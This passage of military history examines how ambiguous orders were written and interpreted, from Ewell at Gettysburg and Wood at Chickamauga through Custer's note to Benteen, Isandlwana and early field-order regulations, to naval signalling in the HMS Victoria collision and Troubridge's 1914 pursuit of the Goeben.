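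Encyclopedia Virginia blames Burnside for giving vague instructions and Franklin for putting too little force into the attack. Burnside probably deserves more of the blame for the morning. By the afternoon, Franklin knew that Burnside wanted more than a probe, so the wording of the first order no longer excuses him.

### Ewell at Gettysburg

A phrase such as "if possible" leaves a decision to the officer on the spot, who can usually see more of what he faces than his commander can. To decide well, he needs to know what losses his commander would accept for the objective. Richard Ewell, one of Lee's corps commanders, did not know this on the evening of 1 July 1863.

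Lee had invaded Pennsylvania, and that day part of his army fought Union troops around the town of Gettysburg. By late afternoon Ewell's corps had driven them through the streets and captured over 4,000 of them by his count. The rest rallied on Cemetery Hill, just south of the town. Ewell had taken over the corps after Jackson's death, only about a month and a half before.

Ewell already disliked the way Lee wrote orders. On 30 June Lee had told him to go to Cashtown or Gettysburg, as circumstances might dictate. Isaac Trimble, a general attached to Ewell's command, recalled him reading the order over several times and asking his officers what "according to circumstances" meant. Trimble left the only surviving account of that meeting. *Issuing and receiving orders* (2012), which quotes it, proposes that Lee wrote the worst orders of the war.

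Nobody has a written copy of the order about Cemetery Hill, and the participants remembered it differently. Ewell wrote in 1863, in *Official Report of Lieut. General Richard Ewell*, that Lee had told him to attack "if I could do so to advantage". Walter Taylor, an officer on Lee's staff who carried a message that afternoon, later remembered a more urgent version. He recalled that Lee could see the enemy fleeing in confusion and thought Ewell needed only to press them to take the heights.

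The best-known version of Lee's order to Ewell is in Lee's report of January 1864, in *Series I Volume XXVII-II Serial 44*. Lee wrote that he had instructed Ewell to carry the hill "if he found it practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the other divisions arrived. In an earlier report, quoted by Old Magazine Articles, Lee did not criticise Ewell. He wrote that his troops had not pressed the attack because they did not know the enemy's strength and it seemed advisable to wait for the rest of the army.

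If Lee's version is accurate, "practicable" might have meant that the troops could physically reach the top, or that the attack was worth the likely losses. Lee also wanted to avoid a general engagement, which is a battle between the main bodies of two armies. If the Union soldiers ran when Ewell advanced, he would take the hill without such a battle and follow both instructions. If they stood, he would have to give up the hill or send in more men and risk a general engagement. Lee had not said whether taking the hill or avoiding that battle mattered more, and Ewell could not find out how the enemy would behave without attacking.

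Trimble argued that the warning no longer applied because the army had already fought a hard battle and should secure what it had won. Ewell had reasoned similarly earlier that day. When Lee first warned him against a general engagement, another Confederate corps was already fighting and the enemy was preparing to attack Ewell's men, so he decided it was too late to hold back and pushed on.

By evening, though, Ewell had little reason to think the warning out of date, because Lee had repeated it knowing how much fighting there had been. Ewell had decided he could attack Cemetery Hill if A. P. Hill's corps supported him, and sent a messenger to ask Lee for that support. Kristopher White and Chris Mackowski write in HistoryNet's *Second-Guessing Dick Ewell* that the messenger soon returned with Lee's answer. Hill had no men to lend, and Ewell was to take Cemetery Hill alone, if possible, but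 still avoid a general engagement. Ewell had asked about reinforcements, but not whether taking the hill mattered more than avoiding a general engagement.

Ewell's critics say he missed the best chance of the battle. John Gordon, whose brigade had taken about 1,800 prisoners, and Harry Hays, another brigade commander, urged him to keep going. Jubal Early, one of Ewell's division commanders, claimed after the war that he too had favoured an attack. Many writers say Jackson would have taken the hill.

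White and Mackowski think Ewell judged correctly. One of his divisions had lost some 2,500 men, his troops were scattered through the town, and his third division was still an hour's march away. The Union had 1,600 fresh infantry and eventually 43 guns on the hill, with about 9,000 more men coming up. Ewell knew few of these figures, but he could see a long enemy line on high ground, he could not bring his own artillery to bear on it, and he had about an hour and a half of daylight left. Early had also sent a second brigade to watch his rear after a report of enemy troops on the York road. Early's later claims are hard to believe, because that evening he had told Ewell that his men were too tired to occupy an empty hill.

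Ewell's failure to occupy the empty Culp's Hill is harder to defend. It stood close to Cemetery Hill and commanded it, and on the evening of 1 July he could probably have put men there without starting a general engagement. He wanted to, but Early persuaded him to leave it to the division still on the road. Union troops got there first, and over the next two days the Confederates lost some 2,500 men trying to take it from them.

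### The report of a gap at Chickamauga

In September 1863 William Rosecrans, commanding the Union's Army of the Cumberland, fought Braxton Bragg's Confederate army near Chickamauga Creek in northern Georgia. On the morning of the 20th, the second day of the battle, the Confederates attacked the Union left. George Thomas, who commanded there, kept asking Rosecrans for more troops. The divisions of Joseph Reynolds, John Brannan, Thomas Wood and Jefferson C. Davis stood to the right of Thomas's hardest-pressed divisions, in that order from left to right.

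Thomas wanted Brannan's division, which he believed was in reserve behind the line, and sent Captain Sanford Kellogg to fetch it. Brannan was in the front line, so he asked his neighbour, Reynolds, whether Reynolds could spare him. *The Limits of Obedience* (Manville, 2005) reports that they agreed Brannan could go, but that Reynolds then began to worry about his right. Reynolds knew that another division had left the line beyond Brannan, but not that Wood had replaced it. He asked Kellogg to tell Rosecrans that Reynolds's division would be exposed.

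After Kellogg rode off, Brannan decided to stay. Powell, in *The Battle of Chickamauga*, says neither Brannan nor Reynolds thought to tell Rosecrans or Thomas. Kellogg therefore reported, in good faith, a plan that Brannan had since dropped. Rosecrans now believed he had a hole in the middle of his line, with Wood on one side and Reynolds on the other.

James Garfield, the chief of staff, usually drafted Rosecrans's orders, but there were too many that morning for one man, so Major Frank Bond, an aide, wrote this one. It directed Wood to "close up on Reynolds as fast as possible and support him." Somebody marked it "Gallop", and it went straight to Wood instead of through his corps commander, Thomas Crittenden, who was with Rosecrans at the time.

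Bond seems to have relayed Rosecrans's order accurately, though some of Rosecrans's defenders blame him for clumsy drafting. In *Series I Volume XXX-I Serial 50*, Rosecrans says he told an aide to write to Wood, telling him to close up on Reynolds and support him, which is almost exactly what Bond wrote. A read-back would have turned up nothing wrong.

Manville thinks that if Rosecrans or Garfield had read the order before it went out, they would have made it conditional. That would have helped, because Wood could have checked "if Brannan has gone" by looking to his left. The condition "if practicable" had not helped at Gettysburg, where Ewell had to guess at the result of an attack.

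### "Close up" and "support"

Closing up on another unit means moving sideways along the line until no gap remains between them. Supporting a unit means helping it fight, often from behind it, and the supporting troops don't have to start out next to it.

If Brannan had left the line, Wood could have closed up on Reynolds and supported him in one movement. He would have shifted his division left until it touched Reynolds's right, protecting Reynolds's open flank. Wood would not have had to choose between the two instructions, which is presumably why Rosecrans did not notice that they could conflict.

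Wood could not close up on Reynolds because Brannan's division was still between them. He could support Reynolds only by pulling his men out of the line and marching them behind Brannan. That would open a gap in the line, although the instruction to close up was meant to shut one.

*Series I Volume XXX-I Serial 50* also contains a dispatch, written after most of the commanders had reported, that describes how Wood decided what the order meant. He was somewhat unsure about it because he could see that Brannan was in the way. But he supposed from the words "and support him" that Reynolds must be in danger. The heavy fighting he could hear to the left made this plausible, so he found a sensible meaning for an order that rested on a false premise.

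Alexander McCook, who commanded the corps on Wood's right, was with him when the order came. In his report, in *Series I Volume XXX-I Serial 50*, Wood says he suggested that McCook close up quickly to prevent a gap, and that McCook agreed. Wood plainly understood that leaving the line was dangerous. According to Powell, McCook had no troops available to replace Wood's. McCook had just received two orders from Rosecrans about sending men to the left, and he took Wood's order as part of the same movement. Lucan might have found the right guns at Balaclava by reading his last order together with the one before, but connecting the orders made McCook more confident in a mistake.

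Wood moved off at about eleven and rode ahead to find Reynolds. He instead met Thomas, who said Reynolds did not need support and told him to go to Absalom Baird, on the extreme left. Wood showed Thomas the order and asked whether he would take responsibility for changing it. Thomas said he would.

By then James Longstreet had attacked. He had formed nearly 11,000 Confederates in five lines opposite the stretch that Wood was leaving, and he sent them forward at about 11:15 without knowing that Wood would go. They caught Wood's last brigade as it moved and overwhelmed Davis's division. About a third of the Union army fled, including Rosecrans, McCook and Crittenden. Thomas held a ridge until evening with what remained, including part of Wood's division. The Union suffered about 16,000 casualties and the Confederates about 18,500, and Rosecrans lost his command.

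In 1882 Wood argued that his departure had made little difference. Rosecrans had just ordered two of Philip Sheridan's brigades away from the right, leaving an opening of nearly three-quarters of a mile, and Wood said the Confederates had come through there. Manville thinks historians should take this seriously, because Davis and Sheridan both reported that the enemy came round Davis's right. But Davis also complained of the withdrawal on his left, and Wood himself had written in his report soon after the battle that the enemy poured through the gap his division had opened. The right was probably in trouble already, but Wood's departure made it much worse.

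### Whether Wood should have asked

Rosecrans thought that Wood should have recognised the mistake from the order itself. He said its wording showed that he meant Wood to close a gap. When Wood found no gap, he should have reported this to his commander, "who was not more than 600 yards from him", and asked for further orders. Rosecrans added that one of Wood's brigade commanders had told Wood that his skirmishers were fighting and the enemy stood in line of battle opposite, which gave Wood a second reason to check before he moved.

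Rosecrans also recalled that only days earlier, after a superior reprimanded him for not occupying a position at Wauhatchie, Wood had protested against "blind obedience to orders" in more than fifty manuscript pages. Rosecrans observed that Wood's discretion at Wauhatchie and his obedience at Chickamauga had both taken his troops out of danger.

In his answer, in *Series I Volume XXX-I Serial 50*, Wood disputes some of the facts. He says nobody was firing on his front when the order arrived, although there had been skirmishing half an hour before and he believed the enemy was there in strength. He read the order as peremptory and moved his men at the double.

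Wood gave his broader argument in an 1882 letter to the *New York Times*, which Manville quotes at length. He wrote that the commanding general receives information from all his subordinates, so his orders express what the whole battlefield requires. An officer who sees only his own part of the field has to assume that his general knows more, or else, in Wood's view, no army could succeed. Wood also denied that he should have distrusted an order because Bond had written it, since an order carries the authority of the general who issues it.

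Lucan had given a similar reason for obeying Raglan. It was a better reason in his case, because he could not see the captured guns. Rosecrans knew more than Wood about the army as a whole, but Wood could see the one fact that mattered, which was that Brannan's division stood next to his own.

The instruction to "close up" made sense only if the space between Wood and Reynolds was empty, so the order itself was evidence that Rosecrans had a wrong picture of the line. Wood might have replied that Rosecrans could have known about Brannan and wanted him to march round anyway, but Rosecrans would hardly have called that closing up.

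Manville largely accepts Wood's principle. He warns that an army would break down if every leader questioned his orders and demanded an explanation, and he asks whom historians would have blamed if Wood had disobeyed and the Confederates had broken through anyway. Here Manville treats asking a question as a form of disobedience. Wood could have got his men ready to march and sent a rider to ask, "Brannan is still here, do you want me to go behind him?" Six hundred yards is a few minutes' ride there and back. Longstreet attacked some fifteen minutes after the order arrived, so Wood might have had his answer in time.

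By Powell's account, Colonel Lyne Starling, the chief of staff of Wood's corps, offered to ride back for clarification, and Powell thinks Wood might have let him if McCook had not been there urging haste. However, Colonel Bestow, a former member of Wood's staff, remembered that an orderly brought the order, took a receipt and rode away at once. If Bestow was right, nobody present could have explained what Rosecrans wanted.

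Wood still should have asked. He had doubts, he said himself that his front was quiet, and he knew that leaving it was risky. But the short distance is also a reason to fault Rosecrans. The historian Glenn Tucker, whom Manville quotes, points out that Rosecrans could have ridden to Wood as quickly as he could send a staff officer, and that he rearranged his line on hearsay without looking at it.

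Rosecrans's favourite comparison is also doubtful. He praised Brannan as a careful subordinate because, in his version, Brannan told Thomas that his skirmishers were engaged and asked whether he should still leave, and Thomas told him to stay. In Powell's account, Brannan decided to stay and told neither Thomas nor Rosecrans. If that is correct, Brannan let the false report stand.

### The story of Wood's spite

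For more than a century, many historians instead attributed Wood's conduct to revenge. In their account, Rosecrans had humiliated him in front of his staff that morning for being slow to relieve another division. When the order came, Wood saw that it would cause a disaster and obeyed it anyway. In Peter Cozzens's 1992 history, which Manville quotes, Wood tucks the paper into his notebook and remarks that it will be useful later. Some say he told his staff that he held "the fatal order of the day" and would not part with it for five thousand dollars.

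If this were true, Wood did not misread the order at all. He understood what Rosecrans wanted and used the words against him.

Manville traces the story to Henry Cist's 1882 book, *The Army of the Cumberland*. Cist had served in that army, but he was in Chattanooga during the battle and did not say who had told him the story. Wood replied to Cist in his letter to the *New York Times*, saying that he had met Rosecrans only briefly that morning. According to Wood, Rosecrans calmly asked why he had not moved sooner, and he answered that he had moved as soon as the order reached him. Powell's account partly supports Wood's. It attributes the delay to Crittenden, who had misunderstood Rosecrans and sent Wood to stand behind the other division instead of replacing it.

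As for keeping the paper, Wood replied that army regulations required officers to preserve their orders. His letter included an account by Bestow, who said that he had put the order away himself, as he did with every order, and that Wood never carried a notebook. William Richards, an officer on McCook's staff, also described Wood and McCook calmly discussing how to cover the move.

Manville goes too far in considering the charge of malice disproved. Wood wrote the letter nineteen years after the battle to defend his name, and his chief witness was a former member of his staff. Wood's memory had also shifted in his favour. In his 1863 report he wrote that he had suggested McCook fill the gap, but in the letter he wrote that McCook had volunteered. Manville learned of the letter from the historian William Glenn Robertson, who had received information about the order from Wood's great-grandson.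 A forum post in *Rosecrans' Staff at Chickamauga* reports that Robertson regards the "fatal order" story as army gossip.

The documents closest to the battle are better evidence than either Cist or the letter, and they make spite unlikely. Wood asked McCook to close the gap, which he would have had no reason to do if he wanted a disaster. In his official statement, Rosecrans charged Wood with a grave mistake and "want of military discretion", and hinted that Wood had been glad to get his men out of danger. He did not mention a quarrel, though he had more cause than anyone to accuse Wood of revenge. Wood had just had to explain one delay, and he may still have been unwilling to risk a second by stopping to ask.

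## Little Bighorn, Isandlwana and the standard field order, 1876 to 1914

On 25 June 1876 Captain Frederick Benteen of the US 7th Cavalry received the last message from his commander, George Custer, who had found a large Sioux and Cheyenne village on the Little Bighorn River in Montana Territory. Like Wood's order at Chickamauga, it contained two instructions that Benteen could not easily carry out together. Custer and the five companies with him were killed later that day.

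The wording of Custer's last message is undisputed. The National Park Service's *Custer's Last Message* gives it as "Benteen. Come On. Big Village. Be quick. Bring Packs. P.S. Bring packs." Custer's adjutant, William Cooke, scribbled it on a page from his memorandum book. According to NPS History, the page is now in the library at West Point, with Benteen's own "translation" of the scrawl at the top.

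Most of what we know about how Benteen understood the note comes from a court of inquiry held in Chicago in 1879. Major Marcus Reno, the regiment's second in command at the battle, had requested the inquiry to clear himself of charges of cowardice. Graham (1951) published the testimony in *The Official Record of a Court of Inquiry*. The witnesses were under oath, but they were describing events from two and a half years earlier. About half the record consists of newspaper columns that the court's reporter checked against his shorthand. Benteen also had his own conduct to defend, and the messenger, John Martin, was a trumpeter in Benteen's company.

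### Speed or the mules

The packs were the regiment's mule train, which carried the reserve ammunition. Earlier that day Custer had sent Benteen to the left with three companies, about 125 men, to search a line of bluffs. Benteen found nobody, turned back on his own judgement and rejoined the main trail ahead of the mules. He was about two miles short of the river when Martin met him.

By Benteen's account, the packs were then some seven miles behind, and he would have had to wait an hour and a quarter for them. He could hurry forward with his companies or arrive later with the mules. Cooke's postscript showed that the packs mattered to Custer, but not whether they mattered more than speed. "Packs" was also vague. In a later account reproduced in Brown's *100 Voices from the Little Bighorn*, Martin recalled Custer asking for "the ammunition packs". If Martin remembered correctly, Cooke left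 out the word "ammunition", which would have let Benteen send for a few mules and leave the rest to follow.

Benteen went on at a trot. He told the court that a sergeant had already passed him with an order to hurry the packs, so he would have gained nothing by going back. He also reasoned that no Indians could reach the train without passing him first.

Martin remembered the packs as much closer. He testified that Benteen sent him back with an order to Captain Thomas McDougall, who commanded the train's escort, and that he found McDougall about 150 yards behind the column. If so, Benteen could have brought the mules with little delay. Martin also said the packs reached the bluffs ten or fifteen minutes after he and Benteen did, while Benteen said it took more than an hour. Martin had no watch and admitted that he was guessing at times, but Benteen had a reason to place the mules far back.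 Benteen's version is somewhat more likely, because Reno sent an officer to hurry the train along and would hardly have needed to if it was just behind.

### What the note left out and Martin added

Cooke left out the time, where Custer was and where Benteen should meet him. He also did not mention that Custer had sent Reno to attack the Indians in the valley. When Benteen reached the river, he saw a dozen or so soldiers on the far side being driven back, and he assumed that the whole regiment was there and had been beaten. He then found Reno's men on the bluffs after their retreat from the valley. He showed Reno the note and asked where Custer was, but Reno did not know either.

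Benteen could not work out the missing details because Custer had not told him of any plan. Benteen described his own orders that morning as "valley hunting ad infinitum" and told the court there had been no plan. A sergeant testified that he had heard Captain Myles Moylan, once Custer's adjutant, say that Custer used to tell him where to send the companies but never what he meant to do.

The reason the order gave for haste, "Big Village", could have meant that Custer needed help against a large number of warriors, or that he wanted more men before the Indians escaped. Benteen asked Martin about the village. In Benteen's version, Martin answered that the Indians were all "skedaddling", and Benteen concluded that he had less need to go back for the packs. Martin denied saying so much. He testified that Benteen asked where Custer was, and that he answered only that he supposed Custer had charged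 through the village by then.

Either answer would have made Benteen think that Custer was winning. But Martin had newer and worse information. On his way back he had looked down from the ridge and seen Reno's battalion fighting. When the court asked why he had not told Benteen this, he replied, "He asked no questions about it." Many years later, Brown records, he told an interviewer that he did not think the court had wanted to hear all he knew.

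The National Park Service suggests that Cooke wrote the order down because Martin had a thick Italian accent. The note kept Custer's words from changing on the way, but Benteen still had to depend on Martin for everything Cooke had left out.

### The order to Durnford

The argument about Isandlwana, in Zululand, is over four words that may never have been in the order. Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom in January 1879. Early on the 22nd he marched part of his force out of the camp at Isandlwana to attack Zulus reported some miles away, leaving Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Pulleine in charge. He also sent for Lieutenant-Colonel Anthony Durnford of the Royal Engineers, who was at Rorke's Drift with about 500 African troops. The main Zulu army attacked and destroyed the camp that day, and Pulleine and Durnford both died there.

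Colonel John North Crealock, Chelmsford's acting military secretary, wrote the order to Durnford. According to his statement in The London Gazette of 15 March 1879, it began with an instruction for Durnford to move up to the camp at once with his mounted men and rocket battery and "take command of it." Crealock specified that the order was "to the following effect". He had copied it into his notebook, but the notebook was lost.

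Historians now generally accept a paper recovered from the battlefield as the order itself. It directs Durnford to march to the camp and does not mention taking command. That omission is weaker evidence if the paper is incomplete, but the evidence other officers gave in 1879 also counts against Crealock.

Major Francis Clery, a staff officer, told the court of enquiry that Chelmsford first asked him to write the order, then almost at once gave the job to Crealock. According to Clery's account in The London Gazette, Durnford was to bring his force "to strengthen the camp". Chelmsford described the order in almost the same terms in his London Gazette despatch. Before leaving, Clery also wrote to tell Pulleine that he would command the camp while his colonel was away. He thought he had mentioned that Durnford was coming to strengthen it. If Crealock was right, headquarters appointed two commanders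 for one camp that morning and warned neither of them about the other. The simpler explanation is that Crealock misremembered, though such a mistake is possible when two officers write orders in the dark.

Lieutenant William Cochrane, who rode in with Durnford at about ten, testified that Durnford took over command from Pulleine. This seems to support Crealock, but Cochrane added that he did not know what was in the order. Durnford may have taken charge simply because he was the senior officer. Pulleine told him two or three times that the orders were to defend the camp. When a messenger reported that the Zulus were retiring in all directions, Durnford decided to go out after them and asked Pulleine for two companies of infantry. Pulleine said his orders did not allow it, though he agreed to send help if Durnford got into difficulties. Durnford rode four or five miles out and met a large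 Zulu force.

Durnford and Pulleine would probably not have had that conversation if they had been sure who commanded the camp. If Durnford had written authority to take command, he had little need to ask. If he was only bringing reinforcements, Pulleine had little obvious reason to give him the report on all the troops that Cochrane describes.

Crealock's version also suited headquarters, because it would have made Durnford answerable for sending troops out of the camp. Crealock thought that Durnford, on taking over the camp, would have been bound by the instructions Pulleine had been given to defend it. Chelmsford forwarded the statement to London on 9 February, less than three weeks after the battle. Durnford had been killed in the battle and could not say what he had been told. Crealock may have believed his account, but he was reconstructing a lost document from memory after a disaster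 for which his general might be blamed.

### From Prussian practice to five paragraphs

In his instructions of 1869, Moltke had already advised senior Prussian commanders to order only what was strictly necessary, to leave out what a subordinate could decide for himself, and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. By that standard Cooke's note left out too much, because Benteen could decide how fast to ride but could not work out where Custer was.

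Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 brought these ideas to the United States. *Commander's Intent: Its Evolution in the United States Army* (Patterson, 1995) describes how American officers rewrote German concepts as if they were their own and illustrated them with examples from the Civil War. Captain Eben Swift of the 5th Cavalry was the most important of these officers in changing how orders were written. He lectured on field orders at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in the 1890s, and in 1897 published an essay that set out a five-part order.

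Tactical Notebook's *The Paradox of the Five Paragraph Order* traces the sequence to a war-games book by the Prussian staff officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois, which Swift had translated from a French version. Patterson names a different Prussian, Otto Griepenkerl, as the model. In both accounts, Swift took the format from Prussian staff work, and neither connects it with the Little Bighorn or any other American defeat.

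The standard field order has five parts in a fixed sequence: the situation, what the commander has to do, the tasks for each subordinate, supplies and baggage, and where to send reports. The sequence helps the reader find each part, but it probably helps the writer more, because he can see when he has left a part empty.

In 1905 the US Army adopted the format in its first Field Service Regulations, and the second paragraph became "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Swift wanted subordinates to know the object of an order, but in 1906 he wrote that only the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions. The Germans he took as his models had also restricted this knowledge, partly for secrecy and partly because they feared that men who knew too much of the plan would be slow to accept a change.

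Swift became more attached to his format while the Prussians moved away from fixed formats. In 1897 he accepted that an officer who had mastered writing orders might do without it. By 1906 he noted with approval that trained officers kept to the model even after long experience. The Prussian regulations of 1908 let commanders omit unneeded paragraphs from orders to troops who had not yet met the enemy, and forbade any fixed format in orders to troops already in contact.

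### Rules for single words

A well-arranged order can still contain a phrase that two people read differently. Britain's *Field Service Regulations Part 1* (1912) addressed this in unusual detail, telling officers to avoid anything "of an indefinite or conditional nature". Its examples included "dawn", "dusk", "should", "may", "if possible" and "if practicable", the phrase Lee reported using to Ewell at Gettysburg. Yet the preceding rule contained a similar condition, requiring officers to confirm spoken orders in writing "whenever it is practicable".

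By about 1914, American officers had a similar rule against phrases such as "try to hold" and "as far as possible". The British wanted to prevent misunderstanding, whereas the Americans objected that such phrases divided responsibility between the commander and his subordinate. The American reason fits Ewell's difficulty better, since Lee had left him to guess what losses were acceptable.

For directions, the British preferred compass points or bearings. An officer might identify a hill as the one 1,500 yards from Chobham church on a true bearing of 272 degrees. He could use "left", "right", "front" or "behind" only when it was quite clear which force he meant. The right bank of a river was the one on the right of somebody looking downstream, and the right flank of a force was the one on its right when it faced the enemy, even if it was retreating. Raglan's first order at Balaclava, which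 sent the cavalry to the "left" of a line of redoubts, would have broken these rules.

The other rules on times and places were equally practical:

- An officer who wrote "12" had to add "noon" or "midnight", and he gave a night two dates, as in "Night 29/30 Sept."
- He wrote place names in block capitals, spelt as on the map, and said which map he was using.
- If troops were to reach a place by a certain time, the time applied to the head of the main body unless he said otherwise.
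- He recorded the hour at which he issued the order and how he sent it.
- Before sending it he read it through at least once and, if possible, got someone else to read it too.

British rules also required the bearer of a spoken order to repeat it to the sender and understand its meaning. The receiver then wrote it down and, if it was important, asked the bearer to sign. If Lucan had written down what Nolan told him and had Nolan sign it, nobody could have argued afterwards over what Nolan had said. American practice was to give an ordinary messenger a spoken order only when necessary, and rarely with more than one instruction. Martin later said that Custer gave him several instructions.

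None of this prevented a commander from being wrong, and the British regulations allowed for that. A subordinate could depart from an order if he knew something the sender could not have known and was satisfied the sender would have agreed. He had to ask first if there was time to do so without losing an opportunity or endangering his command. If he followed the letter of an order when circumstances clearly demanded something else, he would be held responsible for any failure. A commander who changed his orders substantially also had to tell every other unit affected. Pulleine needed that notice if Chelmsford really had given Durnford command of the camp.

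### Custer's message in Swift's format

The inquiry testimony shows roughly what Cooke could have written if he had used Swift's five parts. The wording in the middle column is invented, and the blanks mark facts no witness could supply.

| Part | What Cooke might have written | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Large village on the left bank of the Little Bighorn. Indians believed asleep in their tepees. Reno has gone to attack in the valley. | "Big Village" |
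| Intention | I intend to attack the village at ___. | Nothing |
| Tasks | Benteen will join me at ___ with his three companies, without waiting for the packs. | "Come On", "Be quick" |
| Supplies | McDougall will send the ammunition mules ahead to ___. The other mules will follow. | "Bring Packs", twice |
| Reports | To me, with five companies on the right bank, moving downstream along the bluffs. | Nothing |

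To fill in the third and fourth parts, Cooke would have had to decide whether Benteen should wait for the mules. In the table, Benteen is to go ahead. Custer might have wanted him to wait, but either way Benteen would have known what to do. Benteen would also have known from the last part that the soldiers he saw fighting across the river were not Custer's, and with the first part as well, he could have guessed that they were Reno's.

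The format's blanks would have been harder to fill, because Custer may not have known yet where he would attack. In that case, the format would only have shown Cooke that there was no plan to write down. Filling it in would also have taken time. Martin thought he had waited no more than ten minutes for the short note, while Custer rode on at a gallop. The Prussians might well have considered this an order for troops in contact, for which they had banned the format.

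The statement that the Indians were asleep would have caused the most trouble. Martin testified that Custer looked down on the village, saw only children, dogs and ponies, and told his men they had caught the Indians asleep. Benteen's later estimates of thousands of warriors are probably too high, but there were far more than Custer's five companies could fight. Cooke could have followed every rule for writing orders and still entered Custer's mistake under "Situation". Benteen would then have had more reason to believe it than anything a trumpeter told him.

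The British regulations offered some protection, because an order had to either name the source of its information or say how far the writer trusted it. In reports, officers had to separate what was certain from what they inferred. "No warriors seen" would have been true, and Benteen could have drawn his own conclusions from it. But even that was out of date by the time Martin reached him. Martin was the only person there who knew this, because he had seen Reno fighting, but he was waiting to be asked.

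## Naval signals read in the wrong sense, 1893 to 1915

In its 1912 regulations, the British army told officers which words to avoid. The Royal Navy went further and issued a signal book, a list of ready-made phrases, each with its own group of flags.

### How a flag hoist becomes an order

To send an order, the flagship's signal staff found the phrase in the signal book and hoisted its flags up the mast. The other ships read the flags, looked up the phrase in their own copies and hoisted an acknowledgement. When the flagship hauled the flags down, every ship acted at once. The Admiralty Naval Staff's 1921 study of the battle of Dogger Bank includes the signals "Eight blue", which meant that all ships were to turn eight points (90 degrees) to port together, and "A.F.", which meant "Attack the rear of the enemy".

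Naval captains all read a signal's meaning from the same printed book. That would have spared Lucan some of his trouble at Balaclava, where he had to make out a pencil scrawl and guess where an angry messenger was pointing.

But an admiral can send only the phrases in the signal book. If the one he wants is missing, he has to pick the nearest, and his captains can't tell that he wanted something else. Flags also have no punctuation to show whether groups belong together. "Compass B" flown by itself was an order to steer north-east, but joined to another group it could give the bearing of whatever that group mentioned. Even when captains all read the same phrase, such as "the rear of the enemy", each has to decide which ships it refers to.

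By 1915 all major warships carried wireless, but according to British Battles' *Action off the Dogger Bank*, admirals still relied heavily on flags, even though coal smoke often made them hard to read.

### HMS Victoria

Everyone correctly read the flags that led to the loss of HMS Victoria. On 22 June 1893 the Mediterranean Fleet was exercising off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. Williams describes two columns of battleships, one of six led by Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon in the Victoria and one of five led by Rear-Admiral Albert Markham in the Camperdown. The columns were six cables, or about 1,200 yards, apart. Tryon signalled both to reverse course by turning towards each other.

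*The Victoria Courtmartial*, in the South Canterbury Times, reports that the Victoria's staff commander, T. H. Smith, told the court martial that the manoeuvre needed about ten cables. The total would be ten if each leading ship needed four cables to reverse course and Tryon wanted two cables between the columns afterwards. Navy General Board reports that the court thought Tryon might have confused a ship's tactical radius, the distance she needs to turn 90 degrees, with her tactical diameter, the distance she needs to turn 180. Allowing two cables for each ship instead of four gives a total of six. This fits the theory, but nobody can confirm it because Tryon drowned.

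Markham doubted the signal and delayed. Tryon, who evidently took the delay for slowness, signalled to ask what he was waiting for. According to the Temuka Leader, another captain also thought the manoeuvre impossible and asked the Victoria to repeat the signal, but a repeat could only confirm which flags had been hoisted.

Markham then thought of a safe way to read the signal, in which Tryon's column would circle round the outside of his. He admitted in evidence, reported in Papers Past, that he had never seen this done. But Tryon had often ordered manoeuvres that Markham understood only when Tryon explained them afterwards. Like Wood at Chickamauga, Markham assumed his commander knew something he did not. The Camperdown's captain had been sure the ships would collide until Markham suggested this manoeuvre, and even then he was not convinced that Tryon intended it. Markham also said he had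 forgotten a memorandum in which Tryon allowed commanders to use their discretion in dangerous manoeuvres.

The ships were moving at a little over 8 knots and took nearly two minutes to collide. The Victoria's captain, Maurice Bourke, said that he would have reversed her screw without orders if Tryon had not been there. The Camperdown rammed the Victoria, which sank thirteen minutes later, killing 358 of the 715 men aboard by the count in Naval Gazing's *The Loss of HMS Victoria*.

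The court blamed Tryon's signal for the whole disaster. Newspapers agreed, but *The Victoria Disaster* in the Otago Witness records their regret that Markham had not dared to disobey. Markham could also have signalled "Do you mean to pass outside me?" If Tryon had made an arithmetic error, the question would probably have exposed it.

### Troubridge and the "superior force"

On 30 July 1914, five days before Britain entered the First World War, the Admiralty telegraphed orders to Admiral Sir Berkeley Milne, who commanded in the Mediterranean. The National Archives' *The court martial of Rear-Admiral Troubridge* quotes the text, which survives in the minutes of a later trial. Milne's first task was to help the French bring their African army home by stopping the German battlecruiser Goeben from interfering. He was not to "be brought into action with a superior force" except in consultation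 with the French. The Admiralty added that his squadron was fast enough to choose its moment, and that he must conserve his forces at the start.

Milne passed these instructions to Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge, who commanded four armoured cruisers, an older and slower type of ship than a battlecruiser. Troubridge was to watch the Austrian fleet in the Adriatic, protect the French transports and shadow the Goeben, but was to avoid superior forces until reinforcements arrived.

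Late on 6 August the Goeben turned south, away from the Adriatic. Troubridge set out at midnight to intercept her by six in the morning, but gave up at four. He told Milne that he could only have met her "outside the range of our guns and inside his".

Winston Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty, was scornful. HistoryNet quotes his later explanation that by superior forces he meant the Austrian fleet. He had not wanted Milne's three battlecruisers to fight Austrian battleships without battleships of their own.

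Churchill gave this explanation after the Goeben had escaped, but it fits the telegram as Milne received it. The Admiralty had just told Milne to stop the Goeben, so it can hardly have meant that she was the force to avoid. The remark about speed also makes sense for battlecruisers facing slower battleships.

It made no sense for Troubridge because, by his account, the Goeben was between three and a half and seven knots faster than his cruisers and could choose the moment and the range. She could have sunk his ships one after another before they got close enough to hurt her. The instruction to husband forces gave him another reason to hold back. Churchill probably did mean the Austrians by "superior force", but whether an enemy is superior depends on the ships facing it, and Milne had passed an order written for his battlecruisers to a squadron of weaker ships.

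Troubridge also thought the outcome would depend on the light. Miller writes in *Superior Force* that Troubridge considered the Goeben superior to his cruisers in daylight. He was more willing to fight at night, when nobody could see far enough to use long-range guns. The evening before, he had signalled that he would try to intercept her, on a course that with luck would cross her track at about midnight. On the 7th he could not have met her before dawn. He had also spent the 6th expecting two battlecruisers, which never came.

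A court of inquiry in September thought Troubridge had "a very fair chance of at least delaying Goeben" by damaging her. The Admiralty then had him tried for failing, through negligence or other default, to pursue a fleeing enemy.

The court martial acquitted him in November. It found that he could have engaged the Goeben at other places, but that his orders to keep a close watch on the Adriatic justified his abandoning the chase when he did. It also found him right to consider the ship a superior force in "the particular circumstances of weather, time, and position". The judges therefore didn't rule that one battlecruiser always outmatched four armoured cruisers, and they didn't need to decide what Churchill had meant.

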